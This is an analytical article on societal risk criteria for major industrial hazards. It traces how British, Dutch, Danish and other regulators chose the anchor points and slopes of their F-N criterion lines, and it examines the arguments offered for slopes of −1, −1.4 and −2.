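Plattner (2004), in *An integrative model of natural hazard risk evaluation*, distinguishes two ways a regulator can allow for aversion. The regulator can draw a boundary line steeper than −1, or can put aversion into the risk calculation itself, for example by multiplying the frequency by the damage raised to a power. Plattner considers the second method more explicit, because a boundary line often leaves unclear whether, or how far, the regulator has allowed for aversion. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), note that most proposals for measuring the social cost of accidents use some function of N^α, but they doubt that any function of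 the death toll alone is adequate.

The F-N test and a weighted total agree for a system with only one possible accident size, because dividing F by the criterion value k/N^α gives F × N^α/k. With several accident sizes, the F-N test uses only the largest value of F(N) × N^α/k, while a weighted total uses every accident.

For the chemical store, the N²-weighted contributions are 0.004 from the leak, 0.025 from the fire, 0.08 from the explosion and 0.8 from the toxic cloud, for a total of 0.909. If the regulator limited this total to 0.5, matching the line 0.5/N², the store would be at 1.82 times the limit, compared with 1.60 times in the F-N test. It fails either way, because the toxic cloud makes up 88% of the weighted total.

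The F-N test and the weighted total rank some other activities in opposite order. An activity whose curve follows 0.001/N² all the way to 1,000 deaths passes the F-N test, with a weighted total of 0.0133. A system whose only possible accident kills 10 people once in 50,000 years fails, with a weighted total of 0.002. The activity that passes is more than six times worse by the measure of harm that the slope supposedly expresses.

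The mismatch is larger than for a slope of −1. If no accident can cause more than 1,000 deaths, two activities that just meet 0.01/N can differ by a factor of 7.5 in expected deaths, and two that just meet 0.001/N² can differ by a factor of 13.3 in N²-weighted harm. The second factor rises to 45 if an accident could kill everyone in the world.

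## How did British regulators come to a slope of −1 and an anchor of 50 deaths?

The British anchor goes back to a dispute over oil refineries on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Between 1976 and 2001, British committees and officials put forward four anchor points, and the strictest implies a value of k 300 times lower than the most lenient. The slope came later, in 1991, when a government advisory committee drew a line with slope −1 and no adjustment for large accidents. HSE published only one point in 2001, and its staff later assumed the same slope to turn that point into a line.

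### Four anchor points

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the government set up the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards (ACMH). In 1976 the committee suggested that a serious accident at a plant might be borderline acceptable if its chance was 1 in 10,000 a year. It did not say how many deaths made an accident serious. Later writers took the number to be 10, which gives k = 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 on a line with slope −1.

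The next anchor came from a planning case. According to *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, two oil companies had permission to build refineries at Canvey. Occidental began building in 1972 and stopped in 1973 for a design review. United Refineries had not started, and a public inquiry into whether to revoke its permission led to HSE's first study of the area. Critics questioned the study's methods and risk estimates, so HSE commissioned more work and published a second report in 1981.

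HSE repeated the main result in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992). After safety improvements, the chance of an accident at the Canvey complex causing 1,500 or more deaths or serious injuries was about 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE called this estimate conservative, meaning it was more likely to be too high than too low. If all 1,500 casualties are counted as deaths, k is 0.0002 × 1,500 = 0.3.

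The third anchor comes from a different committee, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances (ACDS). Trbojevic's comparison of European criteria is inconsistent about who drew this line, but HSE's 1992 report credits an ACDS sub-committee, whose study of the transport of dangerous substances by road and rail and through ports was published in 1991. The sub-committee started from the second Canvey report and set the upper limit for a local community at 500 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, so k = 0.1.

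HSE's summary of the study gives no reason for the change from 1,500 to 500. A plausible reason is that the Canvey figure included serious injuries, while the ACDS criteria covered only deaths.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE kept the frequency of 1 in 5,000 but applied it to 50 deaths, which lowered k to 0.01.

| Anchor | Deaths | Frequency per year | k at slope −1 | Limit at 50 deaths |
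|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACMH, 1976, as later read | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Second Canvey report, 1981 | 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 167 |
| ACDS, 1991 | 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 500 |
| HSE, 2001 | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |

Nobody could have worked out the slope from these four anchors, because no line through any two of them falls. Three have the same frequency, so a line through any two of those is flat. The fourth, the ACMH point, has the smallest death toll and the lowest frequency, so a line from it to any of the others rises.

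### How the 1991 committee used Canvey

The ACDS sub-committee wanted a benchmark for existing risks to people living near ports and transport routes. Canvey was attractive because its hazards resembled those in the transport study and because public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had already examined it. HSE acknowledged in 1992 that the comparison involved "reading across" from one hazard to another, and called some of the links to road and rail "rather tenuous".

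The sub-committee applied the line 0.1/N to individual seaports. In one of its tests for road and rail, it applied the same line to a particular major route, or to the whole national trade in a particular substance. A route that passed could not expose the people near it to a higher societal risk than the people of Canvey faced.

The sub-committee also wanted a way to judge the combined risk from Britain's ports, which handled a much larger quantity of dangerous cargo than Canvey alone. It divided the Canvey risk by the tonnage handled there and multiplied the result by the national tonnage to get a "national scrutiny level". If the country handled 20 times as much as Canvey, for example, the level would be 2/N. A national risk near that level called for a closer look at whether operators were taking all reasonably practicable precautions. The sub-committee could not decide whether a risk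 above it was intolerable.

According to HSE's summary, the sub-committee "applied no specific adjustment for aversion to high numbers of fatalities", which left the slope at −1.

After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, HSE proposed that an offshore platform's temporary refuge should fail less often than once in 1,000 years. If failures at that rate each killed all 100 people on a platform, F × N would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which is exactly on the ACDS line. HSE plotted this point on the same chart as the line for illustration and warned readers not to infer that HSE intended a more sophisticated use.

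### What HSE decided in 2001

HSE explained its reasoning in paragraphs 134 to 136 of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It first noted that criteria are hard to set for accidents that cause wide public concern. To add up or compare such risks, a regulator may have to decide how much worse it is to lose a child than an elderly person, or to die of a dreaded disease than of another cause, and HSE observed that there were no generally agreed weights. It described F-N curves as imperfect but helpful "in the absence of much else".

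It then explained where its criterion came from. Parliament had discussed the Canvey reports, and ministers had judged the risk, after improvements, to be "just tolerable". ACDS had later endorsed the limit. HSE therefore presented the figure as a record of what society had been prepared to tolerate, rather than as something calculated from how bad large accidents are.

The arithmetic doesn't fit this account very well. ACDS set its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths, but the 2001 criterion sets the same frequency for 50. On the line 0.01/N, the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year, ten times stricter than the ACDS limit, and the limit for 1,500 deaths is 1 in 150,000. If the 1,500 Canvey casualties were all deaths, the risk that ministers accepted would be 30 times the limit on the line that HSE staff later derived from it. Even if only 500 were deaths, it would be ten times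 the limit.

Part of the gap may come from a change in what the limit covers, though HSE did not give this as the reason. The Canvey estimate was for an area with several installations, and ACDS applied its limit to whole ports, but the 2001 criterion is for a "single major industrial activity". HSE defined this as an activity whose risk is assessed as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. If ten such activities around one town were each allowed 0.01/N, together they would be allowed 0.1/N, the same as the ACDS line.

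ACDS set its lower line, the "negligible" level, at 0.0001/N, 1,000 times below its upper line. HSE's later guidance has the same lower line. The upper line fell by a factor of ten between 1991 and that guidance, so the ALARP region between the two lines became narrower.

HSE also said that the 2001 criterion was directly applicable only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a dam burst or a crush at a sports stadium. It particularly had in mind accidents "where there is some choice whether to accept the hazard or not", and gave the example of a chemical site continuing to operate next to a housing estate.

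HSE treated new housing near an existing site separately, because refusing planning permission costs relatively little compared with altering an existing plant or neighbourhood. It relied first on individual risk, advising against most significant housing developments where a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year.

### A point without a slope

In paragraph 136, HSE gave the point but no slope. Taken literally, a limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people is flat, because it doesn't require larger accidents to be rarer. F(N) never rises as N grows, so any site that meets the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year at 50 deaths also meets it at 500 or 5,000. A site whose only possible accident killed 5,000 people once in 6,000 years would comply, with 0.83 expected deaths a year. The wording also leaves out smaller accidents. A site that killed 49 people every year would not breach this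 criterion, though HSE's other rules would stop it.

HSE knew that readers would want more than one point, and referred them to a discussion of techniques for extrapolating from that point to other death tolls. But the reference number is for a government guide on the use of scientific advice. HSE probably meant to cite *Societal risks*, a 1998 report by Ball and Floyd that it cites in the previous paragraph.

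Six years later, HSE had still not formally declared a policy on F-N curves apart from the one point, according to what UKOPA (2007), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, recorded after a meeting with the regulator. HSE also told the operators that it did not formally include pipelines in its societal risk considerations at that stage, even though the 2001 definition of a single activity explicitly covers them.

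The missing slope came from HSE's circular for its own inspectors, SPC/Permissioning/37, which Stanley and colleagues date to 2012. In it, HSE derived an upper boundary by assuming that the 2001 point lies on an F-N curve with slope −1, "as confirmed by RAPU" (its Risk Assessment Policy Unit). HSE gave no argument for the slope in that passage. It also stated in the circular that Britain had adopted no criterion for societal risk beyond the one in the 2001 publication.

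In practice, the circular's working assumption for inspectors nevertheless became a standard for industry. Stanley and colleagues treat the circular as defining the criteria that companies should use. In their experience, a site that applies its own company's criteria usually has to show that they are at least as strict as HSE's.

HSE was cautious about enforcing the line. In the circular, it calls the region above the line "uncomfortably high" in places where the 2001 publication would have used "intolerable". Its policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It wanted operators to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and expected larger improvements when old plant reached the end of its life.

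### ARICOMAH and the exponent of 1.4

HSE did try counting large accidents more heavily, in a rough screening method called ARICOMAH. Under COMAH, the British regulations on major accident hazards, operators of the most dangerous sites must submit safety reports. Calculating a site's full F-N curve takes a lot of time and skill, so HSE developed ARICOMAH as a method its inspectors could apply quickly.

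The method needs only the largest number of people an accident could kill, Nmax, and the frequency of that accident. The inspector fills in the rest of the curve by assuming a slope of −1, which HSE said past incidents supported. This is an assumption about how often accidents of different sizes happen, while the criterion line's slope, also −1, concerns how often they are allowed to happen.

Suppose a site's worst accident would kill 200 people and is expected 10 times in a million years. The assumed curve is then 2,000/N per million years, up to 200 deaths. Its expected deaths are 2,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/200), which is about 11,800 per million years, or 0.0118 a year. The worst accident accounts for only 2,000 of the 11,800. The rest come from smaller accidents that the inspector has not examined individually.

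ARICOMAH originally turned the curve into a "risk integral", a weighted total like the N²-weighted one in the previous section, but with an exponent of 1.4:

risk integral = sum of f(N) × N^1.4

For the site above, the risk integral is about 51,000 when f(N) is in events per million years.

The circular gives boundary values for both measures without units. The upper boundary is a risk integral of about 500,000 or a PLL (expected deaths) of 75,000, and the lower boundary is a risk integral of 2,000 or a PLL of 520. These values make sense alongside a criterion of 50 deaths in 5,000 years if the frequencies are per million years, the upper line ends at 1,000 deaths and the lower line ends at 100. The reconstruction below is our own arithmetic, not a calculation HSE published.

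| | Upper boundary | Lower boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Line, events per million years | 10,000/N | 100/N |
| Largest death toll assumed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected deaths, reconstructed | 74,900 | 519 |
| PLL in the circular | 75,000 | 520 |
| Sum with exponent 1.4, reconstructed | 520,000 | 1,860 |
| Risk integral in the circular | 500,000 | 2,000 |

The figure of 75,000 is equivalent to 0.075 expected deaths a year, which is 0.01 multiplied by the harmonic sum for 1,000. The lower figure is equivalent to 0.00052 expected deaths a year, or 0.0001 multiplied by the harmonic sum for 100. HSE correctly described the lower boundary line as two orders of magnitude below the upper one. But the lines end at different death tolls, so the PLL values differ by a factor of 144 and the risk integrals by a factor of 250.

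HSE weighted the accidents at each site by N^1.4, but this did not make the criterion line steeper, because HSE obtained the boundary for comparison by applying the same weights to a line with slope −1. For a single-outcome system, a fixed limit on the weighted sum is equivalent to a line with slope −1.4. For the full curves assumed in ARICOMAH, which have slope −1 throughout, the weighting made sites with a large Nmax look worse than a count of expected deaths would.

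Translating the line into expected deaths also made it more lenient for some sites. A site whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 5,000 years is exactly at HSE's published limit, but it has 0.01 expected deaths a year, less than a seventh of the upper PLL boundary of 0.075. Its accident could happen as often as once in 667 years before the site reached that boundary. This leniency mattered less than it would have in a pass-or-fail test, because inspectors used the boundaries to decide how thorough a site's risk assessment should be and how hard its operator should look for further safety measures.

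### Why HSE went back to expected deaths

In the circular, HSE explained that "recent research has questioned" explicit mathematical scale aversion, its term for weighting large accidents more heavily. It therefore preferred PLL, the expected number of deaths. The software still calculated both numbers, but inspectors were to base their judgements on PLL.

The research came from a programme that followed a 2007 public consultation on whether to consider societal risk around major-hazard sites. O'Donnell (2009), writing from inside HSE, described the programme in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*. An internal literature review had found little evidence that the public is averse to accidents merely because they kill many people at once. People reacted more strongly to certain kinds of accident, such as those they dreaded, those that seemed to reveal a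 future danger, and those for which a company or government might be to blame. A second review, by the consultancy ERM, found some support for considering scale in the overall decision, but the opinion it gathered was, on balance, against including scale aversion in the numerical estimate of risk.

O'Donnell also raised the practical objection that an exponent above 1 could produce inconsistent decisions if developers used "salami slicing", splitting a large proposal into small ones. If a developer proposes homes for 100 people where a single accident would kill everyone in them, the homes add 100^1.4, or 631, to the weight of that accident when assessed as one project. If the developer instead submits ten applications for ten people each, and planners assess them separately, the weights add up to only 251. With an exponent of 1, the total is 100 either way. He also noted that a large exponent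 magnifies high death tolls, for which estimates are less certain.

These are reasonable grounds for keeping the exponent out of a screening tool but weaker grounds for giving the criterion a slope of −1, because a regulator can accept that the public has no special aversion to large accidents and still think that such accidents do disproportionate harm. Whether accident records justify an exponent of 1.4, or any other value, is a separate question.

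HSE kept F-N curves when it gave up the exponent. O'Donnell's table of possible measures lists "no significant disadvantages" for them, apart from some concern that they make poor decision tools because they are not a disutility function. He considered PLL easy to understand but less informative. As a possible approach to planning advice, he showed a chart with three parallel comparison lines separating four bands of risk, with no explicit scale aversion. The chart marked the 2001 point and the ACMH point from 1976.

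HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 COMAH sites exceeded the 2001 criterion. The programme was meant to put a policy into effect in 2010 or 2011, but Stanley and colleagues reported in 2018 that the government had still not decided how to implement societal risk.

### After the circular

HSE's page for the withdrawn circular lists no replacement. The closest thing to a successor is a guideline from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), a collaboration between regulators and companies. Trade associations asked HSE in 2020 to clarify what it expected from risk assessments at COMAH sites, and the forum began work on the guideline in September 2021.

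Neilson and Nicholls, of HSE and the consultancy RAS, outline the draft in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*. They note that companies often read *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* as guidance for industry, although HSE wrote it to explain how it regulates. Under the draft, an operator would still draw a cumulative F-N curve for the site and check it against HSE's criteria.

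Aversion enters their procedure later, when operators compare the cost of a safety measure with its benefit and apply an "aversion disproportion factor". Under British law, companies must already spend more on safety than the benefit is worth in money, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. In the withdrawn circular, HSE put the value of preventing one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested upper multiplier of 10, which would make £16.5 million the most an operator had to spend per statistical death prevented. Aversion at this stage changes how much an operator must spend to make a large accident less likely, but it doesn't move the criterion line.

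In November 2025, CATCH (2025), an industry training and networking body, reported that the draft was available for review. Neilson and Nicholls said publication was planned for the first half of 2026. ESR Technology, a consultancy that helped pilot the drafts, still calls the guidance "forthcoming" on an undated page. Until the forum publishes the guidance, the 2001 point remains the only societal criterion HSE has formally put forward for these sites, and the slope of −1 rests on a circular that HSE no longer maintains.

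### Hong Kong and the US Bureau of Reclamation

Other regulators use a slope of −1 with lower anchors. Hong Kong's planning guidelines for hazardous installations have an upper line of 0.001/N, which is ten times stricter than the British line at 50 deaths. At 1,000 deaths, a vertical cut-off lowers the limit from 1 in a million a year to 1 in a billion. Hong Kong's planners thus kept a neutral slope for most accidents and dealt with catastrophes separately.

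The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns large dams in the western states, uses a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year for a dam. Above that level, the case for reducing the risk becomes stronger. On the bureau's chart, which plots the yearly probability of failure against the deaths a failure would cause, the guideline is a line with slope −1. For a dam with only one possible death toll, this is the same limit as Hong Kong's 0.001/N below the cut-off.

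## Why did the Netherlands and others choose a slope of −2?

At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch criterion for a hazardous site and Hong Kong's both set a limit of 1 in a billion a year, but the Dutch line reaches it without a cut-off. The Dutch formula, 0.001/N², matches the Dutch limits for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 review. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's.

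The Dutch government put these figures into a decree in 2004, as targets rather than absolute limits. An authority deciding on a permit, or on new housing near a plant, had to compare the site's F-N curve with the line and take the result into account. The decree did set a binding limit on individual risk of 1 in a million a year at homes, schools and hospitals, which existing plants had until 2010 to meet.

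Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, found that the British and Dutch criteria came from very different legal traditions, but that land use and levels of risk ended up very similar in the two countries. The gap between their lines is therefore a poor guide to how safe people were.

The rules for calculating risk also weakened the line at its far end. The Dutch manual for risk analysis, known as the Purple Book, left out any release of a dangerous substance with a frequency below 1 in 100 million a year. The line falls below that frequency at about 316 deaths. A release that would kill 1,000 people once in 200 million years would be at five times the limit, but analysts following the manual would not include it. (Frequencies below the threshold could still appear on a site's curve, because analysts split each release by wind and weather.)

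The decree is no longer in force. Since January 2024, under the Environment and Planning Act, Dutch planners have considered group risk within "attention areas" around hazardous sites.

### What the early Dutch studies settled

Dutch interest in calculating industrial risk grew out of disputes over land. In 1975 the public debated whether to let liquefied natural gas tankers into Rotterdam harbour, and opponents imagined explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, such projections created a demand to "put some numbers" on the problem.

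Two large studies followed. One, published in 1982 by the consultants Cremer and Warner, estimated the risks to people living near the chemical plants around Rotterdam. The other came from TNO, a Dutch research institute, which received a commission in 1978 to study liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and reported in 1983. TNO used three measures:

- the average number of deaths expected
- the probability that a person at a particular place is killed
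- the probability that an accident kills a certain number of people

The last two became the basis for the criteria in the 2004 decree. The first, expected deaths, did not.

TNO's report does not explain the slope of −2. TNO deliberately did not judge whether the risks of LPG were socially acceptable, because that also depended on economic and environmental questions outside its analysis. It could calculate how often an LPG accident might kill 100 people, but not how much rarer such an accident ought to be than one that kills 10. Policy makers had to choose the anchor and the slope. In *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands*, Ale (2023) credits a government paper from the late 1980s, *Premises for Risk Management*, with setting the course of Dutch policy.

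One Dutch figure from the period does have a clear derivation, but it is a limit on the risk to one person and gives no way to compare an accident that kills 10 people with one that kills 100. In 1972 Buschmann, a chemical consultant at the Ministry of Social Affairs, argued that a 1 in 10 million chance of death per year was negligible. He multiplied the accepted probability of coastal flooding, 1 in 10,000 a year, by the share of residents who would die in a flood, about 1 in 1,000.

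The general purpose of the Dutch line is clearer. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, describes the number of deaths in these criteria as a proxy for social disruption and trauma. A regulator worried about disruption has a reason to choose a slope steeper than −1, but that alone doesn't explain why the slope should be −2 rather than −1.5 or −3.

### A later derivation from the standard deviation

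Vrijling and colleagues at TU Delft later offered a way to derive the square, starting with the whole country instead of a single plant. They set a limit on the expected number of deaths per year plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Both are in deaths per year, so they can be added.

Suppose an installation has one possible accident, which kills N people with yearly probability p. In a year without the accident, nobody dies. Then:

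- expected deaths = pN
- variance = pN² − (pN)² = p(1 − p)N², which is close to pN² when p is small
- standard deviation ≈ N√p

For an accident that kills 10 people with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, expected deaths are 0.0001 a year and the standard deviation is about 0.032, or 316 times as large. For rare accidents, the standard deviation therefore dominates the total.

The slope of −2 comes from the square root. If an accident becomes ten times deadlier, N√p becomes ten times larger. To restore its old value, √p has to fall by a factor of 10, so p has to fall by a factor of 100.

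Now suppose the country has n identical installations and accidents at different sites are independent. Their variances add up to npN², so the national standard deviation is N√(np). If T is the national limit and b is the multiple of the standard deviation, the condition is

nNp + bN√(np) ≤ T

When the first term is small enough to ignore, this becomes

p ≤ T²/(b²nN²)

This is a criterion line with slope −2 and k = T²/(b²n). For example, a national limit of T = 3, a multiple of b = 3 and n = 1,000 installations reproduce the Dutch line, because 9/(9 × 1,000) = 0.001. The table shows the national totals if all 1,000 installations are exactly on the line and every accident is the same size.

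| Deaths N | Limit per installation, per year | Expected national deaths per year | National standard deviation | Expected deaths plus 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 | 3.001 |

The approximation works well for accidents with 10 or more deaths. At one death, the expected number of deaths is too large to ignore, and the total exceeds the limit of 3. Meeting the limit exactly would reduce the allowed frequency to about 1 in 1,600 a year at one death, but would reduce it by only 6% at 10 deaths.

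### Which inputs are policy choices?

The slope follows mathematically only after a regulator has decided to limit the standard deviation. The national limit T, the multiple b and the number of installations n are also choices. Doubling T quadruples k, doubling b divides k by four, and doubling n halves it.

The multiple b also affects where the line becomes steep. If b is 0, only expected deaths count and the slope is −1 throughout. If b is above zero, the slope approaches −2 as N grows, but it may get close only for accidents much larger than those a regulator has in mind. If T is 3 and b is 0.1, the average slope is about −1.2 between 10 and 100 deaths and −1.5 between 100 and 1,000. If b is 3, it is already −1.98 between 10 and 100. A regulator who cared only a little about the standard deviation could accept the whole argument and still draw a line much shallower than −2 for ordinary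 industrial accidents.

The way installations are counted also matters, because an LPG filling station and a large chemical complex with many units each count as one and get the same line. The Ministerie van VROM, the Dutch housing and environment ministry, reports that two advisory councils had criticised the official criterion line for this inequality. The councils also thought officials found the criterion hard to use, partly because group risk is a curve on a graph and can't be drawn as a contour on a map.

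Two assumptions in the derivation matter more for catastrophes. The first is that each installation has a single accident size. If all 1,000 installations instead have F-N curves that follow 0.001/N² from one death up to 1,000, every one passes, but the country has 1.64 expected deaths a year with a standard deviation of 3.65. Expected deaths plus three standard deviations come to 12.6, more than four times the national limit. An F-N test checks each death toll separately, so meeting it at every installation doesn't guarantee that the country meets the national limit used to derive the line.

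The second assumption is that accidents at different installations are independent. If they always happened together, their standard deviations would add up instead of their variances. With the same T, b and n, k would be 0.000001 instead of 0.001, so each installation's limit would be 1,000 times lower. Independence is reasonable for most chemical plants. Jongejan considers it unlikely that two industrial accidents would happen at exactly the same time, unless one sets off the other. Independence is less reasonable for floods, because a single storm could flood several parts of the Netherlands.

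### Denmark, Flanders and the Czech Republic

Danish advisers did set out reasons for a square. In 1989 Taylor and colleagues, in a report known as Environment Project 112, recommended an upper line of 0.0001/N² and a lower line of 0.000001/N². The grey zone between them worked like the British ALARP region. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency lists two arguments that they gave for the slope:

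- A slope of −2 matched "practical situations", meaning past accidents and the results of risk analyses.
- A slope steeper than −1 took account of the extra burden that large accidents place on a community.

The first argument is about how often accidents happen, which does not determine how often a regulator should allow them. If real F-N curves do have a slope of −2, a criterion line parallel to them is equally demanding at every death toll, which might be convenient for assessors. But HSE read the evidence differently and assumed a slope of −1 in ARICOMAH. The second argument supports catastrophe aversion, but it supports any slope steeper than −1 equally well.

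Taylor and colleagues also argued that well-run plants could realistically meet the criteria, and that the group limit of 1 in 10,000 a year at one death would not usually conflict with their individual limit of 1 in a million. For example, a site would be exactly at both limits if 100 neighbours each had a 1 in a million chance of dying in a year and no accident killed more than one of them. With 200 such neighbours, the site would still meet the individual limit but fail the group one. These arguments concern the line's height, not its slope.

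Nijs Jan Duijm, who wrote the agency's 2009 review, noted that a large accident can overwhelm the emergency services and the surrounding community, but he found "no specific arguments to support a curve slope of two" because nobody could quantify those effects. He suggested that the slope could be −1 for accidents with up to about three to five deaths, which emergency services can normally handle, and steeper than −2 beyond 500 to 1,000 deaths.

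He expected such changes to make little difference in Denmark, since a typical site would exceed the limit in the middle of its curve. That depends on which point of the line the regulator keeps fixed. For example, a regulator could change the slope of the line 0.001/N² to −1 between one and five deaths. If the limit at one death stays at 1 in 1,000, the limits at five or more deaths become five times more lenient. If the limit at 10 deaths stays fixed instead, nothing changes above five deaths, and the limit at one death becomes five times stricter.

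Despite his doubts about the slope, Duijm described European practice as converging on a line that starts at 1 in 1,000 a year for one death and falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold rise in deaths. This is the Dutch line. But of the seven countries and regions he reviewed, only the Netherlands and Flanders had adopted full criterion lines for societal risk. The Flemish line was ten times higher than the Dutch one, and Flanders set no societal limit below 10 deaths, where it relied on individual risk.

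The Czech Republic used the Dutch line for existing installations and a line ten times lower for new ones. Both lines have the same slope, so the criteria for new plants are stricter about accidents of every size but no more averse to large ones. Duijm attributes such distinctions to the cost of changing an existing site, but he would phase them out because people living near old plants are entitled to the same protection as everyone else.

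| Criterion | Formula | Limit at 10 deaths | Limit at 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders | 0.01/N² | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands, and Czech existing sites | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Czech new sites, and Danish upper line (1989) | 0.0001/N² | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Danish lower line (1989) | 0.000001/N² | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

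Duijm's summary places the Dutch values in the middle of the 1989 grey zone, but the formulas above put them ten times higher than the zone's upper edge.

### Slopes between −1 and −2

Some regulators have ended up with a slope between −1 and −2, often because they use a risk matrix. A matrix sorts accidents into classes of frequency and severity, and the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cells forms a staircase, which has an average slope. If each class covers a factor of 10, a boundary that drops three frequency classes over two severity classes has an average slope of −1.5. One HSE risk matrix implies this slope.

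France's matrix for hazardous sites has different slopes along its two boundaries. Duijm reads the boundary below which a plant needs no further conditions as having a slope of −2. The boundary above which the authorities must refuse a plant has a slope of −1 for most of its length and −2 at the most severe end. In the version he prints, accidents in the worst class are unacceptable at every frequency, so for them the matrix works more like a cut-off than a slope. The classes depend on how many people an accident would expose to dangerous effects, not how many it would kill, so the comparison with an F-N line is approximate.

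American proposals for nuclear safety used exponents near 1.2. Lines with each of these slopes through the Dutch limit for 10 deaths would give the following limits for 1,000 deaths.

| Slope | Limit at 1,000 deaths, per year |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 10 million |
| −1.2 | 1 in 25 million |
| −1.5 | 1 in 100 million |
| −2 | 1 in 1 billion |

Over a hundredfold range in the number of deaths, steepening the slope from −1 to −1.2 changes the limit by a factor of 2.5, which is small compared with the errors in the risk estimates. Duijm notes that teams analysing rare accidents can easily differ by a factor of 100 because they use different data. That is as large as the difference between slopes of −1 and −2 over the same range.

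### Dutch floods

The Netherlands did not apply the slope of −2 to flooding, its largest hazard. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the mathematician Van Dantzig used cost-benefit analysis to work out how high the dikes should be, weighing the cost of raising them against the losses this would prevent. Jongejan compared the two policies in 2008 and found that the flood analyses counted 100 deaths as 100 times as bad as one, while the industrial criteria gave large death tolls more than proportional weight.

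He illustrates the difference by valuing a single death at €1 million. An accident that kills 100 people then costs €100 million with linear values and €10 billion with quadratic values, which correspond to a slope of −2.

His rough figures for flood risk show how much this could matter. He takes a dike system with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and assumes that a flood would kill about 1% of the people behind it. If 100,000 people live there, a flood would kill 1,000, so the expected toll is one death a year. Preventing those deaths would be worth spending up to €1 million a year if they are valued linearly, and up to €1 billion a year if they are valued quadratically. The flood's frequency is also a million times the limit that the Dutch industrial line sets for 1,000 deaths.

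That last comparison is uneven, because the industrial line applies to one plant and a dike system protects a whole region. Jongejan also warns against concluding that the government should move money from industrial safety to flood defence. If preventing a flood death costs more than preventing an industrial one, it may be efficient to accept a higher risk from floods. He objects to the industrial criterion being uniform. Flood standards varied from place to place with the costs and benefits of protection, but every hazardous site had the same line, regardless of its size or what safety measures would cost there. The authorities did let Schiphol airport exceed the criterion, because meeting it would have been too expensive.

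The government could have removed the inconsistency by using quadratic values in its flood analyses. Jongejan expected that deaths would then dominate the results. The government could also have dropped the F-N criteria for industry and used expected deaths for both hazards. He doubted that this would work, because the expected deaths from very rare accidents are usually negligible, and a risk-neutral calculation would be unlikely to capture the anxiety that large accidents cause.

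## Which reasons for a particular slope hold up?

Regulators and their advisers have defended particular slopes by pointing to accident records, public anxiety about large accidents, and how little anyone knows about the largest ones. The main argument against a steep slope is that every life should count the same. Some of these arguments support treating a large accident as worse than several small ones, but none supports a slope of −2 in particular.

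### Accident records

British sources have defended both a slope of −1 and an exponent of 1.4 as matching the historical record of accidents. The argument is that if people have put up with the pattern in that record, it shows how much rarer they need large accidents to be, so the criterion line should have the same slope.

The case for a slope of about −1.2 uses two British figures. Fires that killed 10 or more people happened about once a year, and rail accidents that killed or seriously injured 100 or more happened about once in 15 years. From the first figure to the second, the number of people rises tenfold and the frequency falls 15-fold. The logarithm of 15 is 1.18, so a line through the two points has a slope of roughly −1.2.

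But the rail figure includes serious injuries as well as deaths, while the fire figure includes only deaths. If some of the 100 rail casualties survived, the second point should be further left and the slope steeper.

| Share of the 100 rail casualties who died | Deaths | Slope from the fire figure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | −1.2 |
| Half | 50 | −1.7 |
| A fifth | 20 | −3.9 |

The figures also come from two different hazards, and a line from a point on one hazard's curve to a point on the other's need not have the slope of either curve. To find the slope for fires and rail accidents together, an analyst would have to add the frequencies of both hazards at both sizes. Suppose that every rail casualty died. If rail accidents with 10 or more deaths also happened once a year, and no fire killed 100 or more people, the combined slope would be −1.5. If such rail accidents instead happened once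 in five years, and fires killed 100 or more people once in 20 years, it would be −1.0.

Even a consistent record of one hazard may be too short to determine the slope. For a curve that is straight on logarithmic axes, the standard error of the estimated slope is about α/√n, where α is the size of the slope and n is the number of accidents. With one accident a year that kills 10 or more people, 35 years of data and an estimated slope of −1.2, the standard error is 0.2. The true slope could easily be anywhere from −0.8 to −1.6, which includes both −1 and −1.4. Distinguishing −1.2 from −1 by two standard errors would take about 144 accidents, or 144 years of records at this rate.

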